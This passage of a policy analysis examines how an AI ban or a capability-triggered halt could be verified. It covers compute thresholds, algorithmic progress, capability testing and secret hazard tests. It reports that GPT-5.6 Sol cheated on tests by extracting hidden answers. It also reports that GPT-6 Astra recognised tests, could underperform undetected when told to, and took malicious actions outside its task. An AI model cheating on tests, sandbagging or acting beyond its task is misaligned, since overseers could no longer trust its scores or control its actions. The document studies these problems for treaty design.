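| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1,800 H100s |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 440 H100s |
| 16 times | 256 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 62 H100s |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4 H100s |

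Even at the slowest rate of progress, satellites would fairly soon be unable to verify the loose limit, because the size of cluster that matters falls from 16,000 H100s to 10,000 in about five months. Negotiators who accepted a one-year margin would start from about 63,000 H100s and have another fifteen months. A 10,000-chip site that needs 6.3 years for a 10²⁷ run today could train an equally capable model in eight and a half months after two years of threefold annual progress, or in about two months with sixfold progress.

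MIRI's limit cannot be lowered as far. To keep the four-year margin after two years of threefold annual progress, the draft would have to require monitoring of any cluster of more than about two H100s, instead of sixteen. With sixfold annual progress, a single H100 would exceed the limit. MIRI set its limit below the level at which it expects danger, so some erosion is tolerable, but nobody knows how much.

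It's unclear whether these rates would continue under a ban. In an experiment discussed in Epoch AI's review, switching to a newer model design brought larger gains in larger training runs. If much of the measured progress comes from running the same ideas at larger scale, a ban on large runs would also slow the progress that makes its limit less effective. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this, reporting that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Improvements in data would be harder to slow, because people could keep using existing models to produce better data.

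Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many small clusters connected by the internet, would also make a dangerous run harder to find by looking for buildings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an amendment to its draft that limits the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. The author calculates that this would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands, each of which technicians would have to visit. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments.

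### What this means for each agreement

Each time the parties to a ban lower its limit to keep up with better algorithms, inspectors have to search for existing chips again. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors need to search only when the agreement starts, but that search covers only clusters above the size that matters then. Under a limit of 10²⁷, a company with 5,000 H100s might never have had to register them, but two years later, under a lower limit, inspectors would need to know where they were. Negotiators who want a loose ban would therefore do well to have small clusters registered from the start, even if the ban places no restrictions on them.

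Lowering the limit also means monitoring more sites and stopping more harmless work. Waiting has a different drawback, because states can't make researchers forget a method, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks states could recover, with difficulty, from losing track of chips, which they can buy back or seize.

The threshold for declaring runs poses the same problem for a capability-triggered halt, since a model that nobody tests can't set off the trigger. The hypothetical treaty required states to declare runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. About 2,500 H100s can do that in three months, which is already too few for satellites to reveal reliably. After two years of progress at sixfold a year, 70 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. The testers would have to examine far more models, from developers who had never dealt with them.

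The danger from hidden sites also grows. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the trigger today, which would take a hidden site with 10,000 H100s just over three years. Two years later, at the sixfold rate, the site could train an equally capable model in about a month. The parties might keep testing every declared model and finding nothing while the dangerous one was at the hidden site.

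One advantage of a halt here is that development continues in the open, so testers can see how capable small runs are becoming and lower the declaration threshold based on what they find. Under a ban, officials would see only the models the limit still allows and would have to guess how much a hidden project had gained from better methods.

However, a halt also lets the research that erodes the threshold continue until the trigger is reached. After that, the faster catch-up rates probably apply, because a model with the dangerous capability exists and other developers know it can be built. If the tested model needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed to match it fell 16-fold in the following year, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish that in a little over two months.

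## Whether capability tests can decide when a halt begins

Even if inspectors find every chip and developers declare every run, a capability-triggered halt begins only when somebody decides that a test score is high enough. That decision, which rests on one of the six facts inspectors must establish for such a halt, may be difficult because the treaty would set one threshold, but testing may not produce a single score to compare with it. In June 2026, testers tried to produce one for a leading model and got three different scores.

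### One model, three scores

METR (2026) set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, on its usual software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

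Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

Suppose a treaty required a halt at 40 hours, about one working week. The table applies that trigger to METR's three results under each of the three rules a treaty might adopt for handling uncertainty.

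| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Halt if the estimate reaches 40 hours | Halt only if confident it is above 40 | Halt unless confident it is below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No | Borderline |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

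If the parties go by the estimate alone, Sol is legal under METR's standard scoring but triggers a halt under the other two, although the model and its answers are the same in every row. A rule for handling uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either. Parties that halt only when they are confident a model is above the trigger would have to ignore an estimate of 71 hours, because its interval starts at 13 hours. Parties that halt unless they are confident it is below the trigger would have to argue about an interval that ends exactly there.

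METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. Under a treaty, this rule would favor developers whose models cheat more, since those models would score lower and stay legal for longer. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with a great deal of software engineering ability when it may only have found the answer, though a model's skill at finding hidden answers should also worry a government. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have revealed the most.

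METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems reasonable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. But METR's conclusion is an expert judgement based partly on scores from the company being tested, so a rival government would have to trust both METR and OpenAI.

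Chinese officials would have a particular reason for suspicion. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that safety assessments rely mostly on standards American institutions wrote for American firms' products. That objection would be hard to answer if American testers could choose among three scoring rules after seeing the results. Negotiators could fix the rule in advance, but they would also have to fix the instructions given to the model, because METR believes their exact wording affects how often a model cheats.

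Refusals cause the same problem as cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, with a threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to Sol, scored 63%, but it declined to answer many questions, and counting those refusals as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because it wants a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows, whereas a developer trying to avoid a halt would argue for the lower one.

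### What a failed test leaves open

Even with agreed scoring rules, tests can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued that testers who made enough effort could put a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but couldn't establish an upper bound or reliably forecast what later models would do. They expected these limits to persist under existing methods. Scher and Thiergart applied this argument to treaties the same year, concluding that inspectors might be unable to verify many of a model's important properties even if they could prove that they had tested the right model securely.

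Two years later, developers acknowledge that their own tests can understate a model's capabilities. OpenAI calls its results for Astra "a lower bound on potential capabilities," because better prompting, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out more.

A long series of failures is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. Suppose a model fails 100 times in a row. If its true success rate were 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. But a state that ran the model 1,000 times at a 3% success rate would succeed about 30 times, and for some purposes, such as breaking into a particular system, one success is enough. The calculation also assumes that the state prompts the model no better than the testers did.

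The length of a test can also change its result. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it the source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas of their own. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

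Two competent teams also reached different conclusions about Astra. Irregular, a security company that tested it for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its defences in place. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw Astra break through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system when they set it to a very high reasoning effort and let it direct up to 64 copies of itself. An inspector with only Irregular's report would have had much less reason to call a halt.

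Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Astra remarked on being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so without detection when testers instructed it to. OpenAI has not found Astra underperforming without being told to, but says it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried.

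OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, recommends that testers who suspect a model of holding back either find a way to overcome it or assume a cautious upper bound on the true score. Parties to a treaty could adopt the same rule, but they would have to agree on how to calculate the bound, and the developer would want it low.

Tests also become outdated. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known software flaws, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training, since on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. It is also retiring a biology test in which some interim versions of the model noticed a label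 in the test environment that revealed how many answers were correct. A treaty that named its tests in an annex could be out of date within months, so the parties would have to give some body the power to replace the tests.

The score at which a model becomes dangerous is a guess. OpenAI set the thresholds for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them was difficult. One test asks the model to predict how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The protein isn't dangerous, but OpenAI treats the skill as a stand-in for more worrying design work. Astra scored 0.40, clearly below the threshold of 0.60. But Baker and colleagues point out that even when a score is perfectly verified, a separate analysis is needed to show that the rule addresses the danger.

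None of this weakens a positive result. If a model writes a working attack on a real browser, that proves it has the ability. Current tests can therefore support a duty to halt once testers have demonstrated an ability, but they are much weaker grounds for certifying that no halt is needed.

### What a tester needs from the developer

A failed test means more if the testers were able to try hard, and the developer largely controls whether they can.

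Testers need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers can produce versions that don't refuse, which they call "helpful-only" or "railfree". Testers also need the versions the developer saved during training, since these can show when an ability appeared and how fast it grew.

Testers should also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on tasks like those in the test. A state that controls a model can fine-tune it at any time, so a test without fine-tuning understates what that state could get from it. Testers also need time, because one attack took Astra more than a day. Seeing the model's raw reasoning, the text it generates while working, helps too because it can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the final answer.

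What outside testers actually received from OpenAI in 2026 varied a great deal. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got some of the best access, while the UK AI Security Institute had limited testing time:

| Tester | Model | What the tester worked with | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and railfree versions, raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the published report |
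| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra | Tests of whether the model stays in scope, and of how easily monitors can follow its reasoning | Limited time; monitoring tests on multi-step tasks not completed |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | A near-final version | Three days, with visible reasoning for two of them |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, with OpenAI's safety filters off | Main knowledge scores come from the version that still refused some questions |

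METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include fine-tuning or versions saved during training. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but thought they were poor evidence either way, because of its short testing period and Astra's frequent remarks about being tested.

Government institutes can compare models from rival companies, as a halt covering every developer would require. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of a British government institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The institute had already seen strong results from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the gains in cyber ability were not limited to one model family. Other developers may therefore be close to a trigger when the first one reaches it.

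All this access depended on the company's consent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Treaty testers would need a right to report a positive result to the other parties, even if the developer objected. Foreign testers would also have to work around test content that must stay secret.

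METR says that tests before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. Evaluators embedded in the company could have such access, but Mowshowitz says that companies haven't yet kept their promises to these evaluators.

### When to test, and where to set the trigger

Testing before release is the easiest to arrange, because the developer has a finished model and a reason to cooperate, but it comes too late for some dangers. A model that can automate AI research is most useful to its developer before outsiders know about it, so testers would have to examine it before internal use. A model with strong hacking skills can do damage even earlier, while the developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the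 level it calls Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Some triggers are designed to be met only after AI progress has sped up. One of the framework's two definitions of Critical self-improvement requires AI to produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, developers would have made about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before the trigger was reached. The other definition, an AI research scientist better than any human, is an earlier sign, but testers would have to recognise such a system.

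The parties can calculate how far capability might grow between scheduled tests. Suppose it doubles every *d* months, testers return every *t* months, and running the test, confirming the result and stopping work takes another *r* months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test. By the time work stops, its capability has grown by a factor of

2^((t + r) ÷ d).

If capability doubles every four months and tests are three months apart, capability grows by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7 times, between tests. If responding takes another month, capability doubles before the halt begins, so the trigger would have to be set at half the dangerous level.

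| Time between tests | Growth before work stops, doubling every 4 months | Growth before work stops, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 3.4 times | 11 times |

These figures include the month for responding. Halving the doubling time squares the margin.

The trigger also needs a margin for measurement error. When METR counted cheating as failure, the upper end of its interval for Sol's time horizon was 40 hours, about 3.5 times the estimate of 11.3. Multiplying this by the factor of 2 gives a total margin of about 7. If the parties thought models became dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of human work, they would have to set the trigger at about 23 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that would stop development about eleven months before the expected danger, and measurement error accounts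 for about seven of those months.

Better tests would reduce that part of the margin, but more frequent testing wouldn't. The margin also doesn't include the dispute over cheating. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is a factor of 24, or about 18 months of progress at the same rate.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but models can improve in jumps. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the system card for Astra eight weeks apart. At a four-month doubling time, capability would grow about 1.4 times in eight weeks. The British institute measured how long a maths problem, in human working time, each model could solve without writing out its reasoning. That length rose more than eightfold, from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 for Astra, though the institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Nobody would use this skill alone as a trigger, but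 a margin of 2 wouldn't cover a similar jump in a skill that mattered.

Dong wants verification to be continuous and jointly designed because models change quickly. This would take considerable labor, since the browser test alone took 41 hours of supervised work.

### What crossing OpenAI's line changed

OpenAI's framework is the closest thing to a real trial of a capability trigger. Its 2023 version allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version sets its levels by capability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

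Astra tested this rule in August 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical level |
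| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

The early warning worked fairly well. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion from a few days of preliminary results and announced it the next day. It acted on doubt, without waiting for proof. The two rules would have started a treaty halt 25 days apart, and in that time the hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s would do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

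The stop was partial and short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the large run resumed four days before OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, and the release came two days after the declaration. This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards. It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to the capability finding. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part, and says it held back larger runs while it raised its security standards.

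Crossing the threshold did change how OpenAI worked. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and required alignment tests before internal use. At release, it limited Astra's strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

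OpenAI decided whether these safeguards were enough. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The evidence was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to break into systems outside its task 56% of the time and Astra never did. In the British institute's simulations, which posed a different problem, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't know how much that affected the model's behaviour.

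Inspectors could have used chip records to confirm when the large run stopped and restarted. To judge whether it should have restarted, they would have needed to assess OpenAI's security and the reliability of its monitoring, which is more like reviewing a safety case than checking a test score.

The outcome also depended on which capability the rule named. Sol was at OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, one step below Critical, when its system card appeared in July. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity less than eight weeks later. It solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, but it was still below High in AI self-improvement, so a treaty that triggered only on automated AI research would not have stopped it.

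In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A verified halt that covered its competitors would remove much of that reason to continue. A company can also change its policy on its own, whereas a state would need the other parties' agreement to raise a treaty's trigger.

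## Secret hazard tests and what a foreign inspector must see

OpenAI could judge Astra's results for itself because it owned the model and ran most of the tests. Under a capability-triggered halt, a rival government would also have to believe the results, but nobody wants to show a rival the most important tests.

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon consists of questions about making one and their correct answers. Publishing the test spreads the knowledge the testers want to guard. It also spoils the test, because later models may be trained on the answers along with other text from the internet. If the testers keep the test secret, a rival government has only their word that the questions were hard, that the declared model answered them, and that the reported score is accurate.

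### What each side wants to hide

The conflict involves three separate secrets: the test questions, the model and the result.

If biology questions leaked, the main danger would be terrorists getting them, since the American and Chinese governments presumably both employ people who already know the material. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants the knowledge to reach third parties. Cyber questions are harder to share because a question may rest on an unrepaired software flaw, which anyone who reads it can exploit.

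The methods testers use can be as sensitive as the test questions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A rival that learns how testers bring out a dangerous ability can use the same method on its own models. It could also use the test's scores to track its progress toward building that ability.

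The model is the most valuable of the three. A rival with a copy of its parameters could run it, train it further and remove its safeguards. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, but according to the Asia Society, people in Washington can easily read this as pressure to share sensitive American technology.

A test result can reveal a strength, such as a model's ability to break into well-defended computers, or a weakness, such as a country's lag behind its rival. A capability-triggered halt requires states to disclose at least whether a score is above the trigger, and both parties must know the trigger. The United States treats a similar threshold as secret. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring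 models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Asia Society attributes the classification to concern that published thresholds could reveal information about cyber operations. A treaty with a cyber trigger would require the United States to agree on such a threshold with China.

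### Why openness can prevent an agreement

Governments have faced the same conflict over ordinary weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often pay for arms races when they could negotiate the same balance of power at less cost. They argue that fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving its rival enough access. In their account, that access may also teach inspectors things that would help their own government in a war. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two cannot make a deal.

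In their model, one state can try to arm while the other monitors it. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out the small discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

*S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for complying. *G* is what the arming state would gain from new weapons, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

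With invented values of λ = 5%, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 0.2, the temptation is 0.05 × 40 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the monitor needs about a 14% chance of detecting each attempt. If satellites and spies give it only a 5% chance, the deal fails without inspections. Inspections that raise the chance to 30% would be enough, but they also improve the monitor's prospects in a war. If those prospects improve so much that the monitor would rather attack than keep the deal, the other state will not let the inspectors in.

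Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure that Germany was militarily weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and accepted inspections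 in the rare cases where they expected to reveal little.

Domestic politics may matter more than this account suggests. Coe and Vaynman think domestic hawks can block agreements mainly because adequate inspections are so dangerous. But New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

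Harack and colleagues call the same trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. It is unusually severe for hazard tests. An inspector can count missiles without seeing their blueprints, but an inspector checking whether a biology test is hard enough has to read the questions or trust someone who has.

### What testing bodies share and withhold

Testing bodies mostly share their methods and total scores but withhold the questions. The US testing centre CAISI, now called CAISSI, helped its partner, the American company Scale AI, to develop a chemistry test called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and reported that they were generally 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. Because the test's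 developers withhold the questions, a foreign government knows the scores but cannot tell whether 67% is alarming.

Since April 2024, the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting, according to the Asia Society. The agency and Anthropic also developed filters for dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body.

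In 2026 the American government began withholding results too. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though it kept testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

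The government has also kept its testing rules secret. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what its voluntary testing framework contained or who had seen it. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

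Not all of this secrecy protects dangerous knowledge. The Hindustan Times' sources describe officials struggling over control of model testing, and AP quotes critics who fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. But a foreign government can't tell whether officials withheld a result because it is hazardous or because it is inconvenient.

China's arrangements would be no easier to check. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions, several of which test models, but it does no testing itself. The Asia Society finds that in both countries the bodies with the most testing expertise tend to lack authority.

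Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals could share. They considered whether cooperation might advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification research and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. They based this on reasoning rather than measurements of what has leaked, and they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder areas. They suggest, for instance, that rivals could test models together for false or biased content without revealing much. But a government is unlikely to halt AI development over such content, and the abilities that could trigger a halt are mostly the hardest to test together.

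### Ways to check a secret test

A treaty could handle the secrets in at least six ways, which differ in what the foreign side gets to see:

| Arrangement | Test questions | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common methods, national questions | Host keeps them | Host keeps it | Host reports it |
| Foreign witness at the host's test | Witness may glimpse some | Host keeps it | Witness sees it |
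| Joint testing by several institutes | Institutes share them | Institutes get access | Institutes share it |
| Trusted third party | Third party holds them | Third party gets access | Third party reports it |
| Cryptographic commitment | Foreign side sees a sample afterwards | Host keeps it | Host reports it |
| Sealed computer | Machine hides them | Machine hides it | Both sides see pass or fail |

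Shared test methods would be the easiest to negotiate. The parties would agree on the number of questions, the hours of elicitation and the scoring rule, and each would write its own questions. Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that there can be a fine line between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it. He suggests moving to broader approaches if detailed exchanges are too risky.

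The parties still couldn't tell whether the two sets of questions were equally hard. To check, they could run both sets on an older model that anyone can download and compare the scores. If the model scored 30% on the American questions and 45% on the Chinese ones, the American test would probably be harder, and a 50% trigger would represent different levels of capability in the two countries. However, a state could report a false score. It could also train its model to fail the questions it wrote.

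A foreign witness could watch the host's institute run the test and confirm that the testers spent the agreed hours and made the agreed number of attempts. But being in the room would not be enough to confirm which model was answering. Even the host's own government may depend on the developer for help with testing. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former US official says that earlier government tests involved "a lot of hand holding" by AI companies, which explained what they expected the model to do.

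Joint testing, which Britain and the United States have tried as allies, would give better evidence because several teams can try different ways to bring out an ability. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint tests may require privileged access to both the testing systems and the models, and that a participant could compromise either. Rivals would also have a reason to withhold their best elicitation methods. A joint test might therefore bring out less than each could alone, so a low score would be weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

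A trusted third party, such as a neutral government or an international agency, could see both the test questions and the model, and tell the parties only the result. Each party would have to trust the third party's skill without seeing its evidence, and would worry that the other had recruited its staff as spies, as Iraq worried about the UN inspectors. An agency that held both countries' questions and had access to their best models would also be an attractive target for espionage.

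A cryptographic commitment lets the host fix the test before running it, without revealing it. The institute adds a long random string to each question and publishes the hash of each combined text. Nobody can work back from the hashes to the questions, but if the institute later reveals a question and its string, anyone can check that neither has changed. It can commit to its scoring rules in the same way, which would stop it from choosing among several scores afterwards, as METR's testers could have done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

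A rival can then ask the host to reveal a random sample of questions. Suppose a model would score 60% on 200 fair questions. To bring the score below a 50% trigger, the host would have to replace 34 of them with impossible ones. If the rival picks 20 questions after the test, the chance that at least one is impossible is about 98%. The check works only if the rival's experts can recognise an impossible question. A careful cheat would instead make every question slightly too hard, and experts could disagree about whether that had happened. Each check also uses up a tenth of the questions, and in cybersecurity the host might have to reveal flaws that nobody has fixed.

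### A sealed computer that reports only pass or fail

Inspectors have experimented with a similar device, called an information barrier, for nuclear warheads. A warhead's radiation reveals details of its design, so the host won't let a foreigner measure it directly. Instead, a detector in a closed box takes the measurement, compares it with agreed properties, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass, and shows a green or red light. American, Russian and international experts worked on such systems from the 1990s, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

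The host must be sure that the box contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector must be sure that no hidden switch can turn the light green. The two sides can design the box together and build several identical copies, from which the inspector chooses one at random to use and another to take apart. Despite decades of work, no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to identify a warhead, so the method is promising but unproven.

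For AI, the machine could sit in the jointly trusted data centre. The host would load an encrypted model, the inspecting state would load encrypted questions, and only the agreed answer would come out. Because the inspecting state writes the questions, it has no reason to doubt that they are hard enough, which is a large advantage over the other arrangements. But it has a reason to make them too easy, since a high score would halt its rival. The machine could guard against this by running the same questions on an agreed older model and rejecting the set if that model scored too high. Bucknall and colleagues report that early experiments suggest testers can build evaluation environments that keep test data private. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices for verification.

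The rules would also have to limit repeated tests. If an inspector could run the same 200 questions again with a different pass mark each time, eight pass-or-fail results would be enough to find the exact score, because they can distinguish 256 possibilities and there are 201 possible scores.

A sealed computer still leaves three things unproved. The first is whether the host loaded the model it trained or a weaker one, which only chip records and reruns can settle. The second is whether the machine works as both sides designed it, a problem Harack and colleagues raise for this kind of test. The third is whether the model could have scored higher. Plutonium gives off the same radiation regardless of the inspector's effort, but a model's score depends on elicitation, and testers improve their elicitation by reading its answers. If they can't read the answers, they can't tell whether the model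 misunderstood the instructions, recognised the test or cheated. A sealed computer therefore suits fixed question sets such as DualChem much better than long tasks in hacking or AI research.

### The secrets that a ban exposes

Verifying a ban also exposes secrets, but inspectors can get what they need without seeing the rest more often than they can with a capability-triggered halt. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent with its rules on managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that whatever it has hidden does not break the treaty. No government has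 requested a challenge inspection, so these rules have had little testing in a real dispute.

Managed access would suit a ban that requires chips to stay off. A host can cover its screens and cables while inspectors count racks and check that they draw no power. If a state uses five of its 50 computer halls for prohibited work, inspectors who choose ten halls at random have a 69% chance of entering at least one of the five. Under a complete shutdown, a running hall is itself evidence of a breach. Managed access would help much less with a capability test, because testers need to examine the model and its answers, which the host would want to cover.

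States can also limit what an instrument measures. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. A meter that showed only whether a data centre hall's power use was above an agreed level would apply the same principle. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty, so agreeing on sensors doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last.

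| Secret | Needed for a ban? | Needed for a halt? | How well a state can protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Yes | Yes | Poorly, but satellites already reveal the largest sites |
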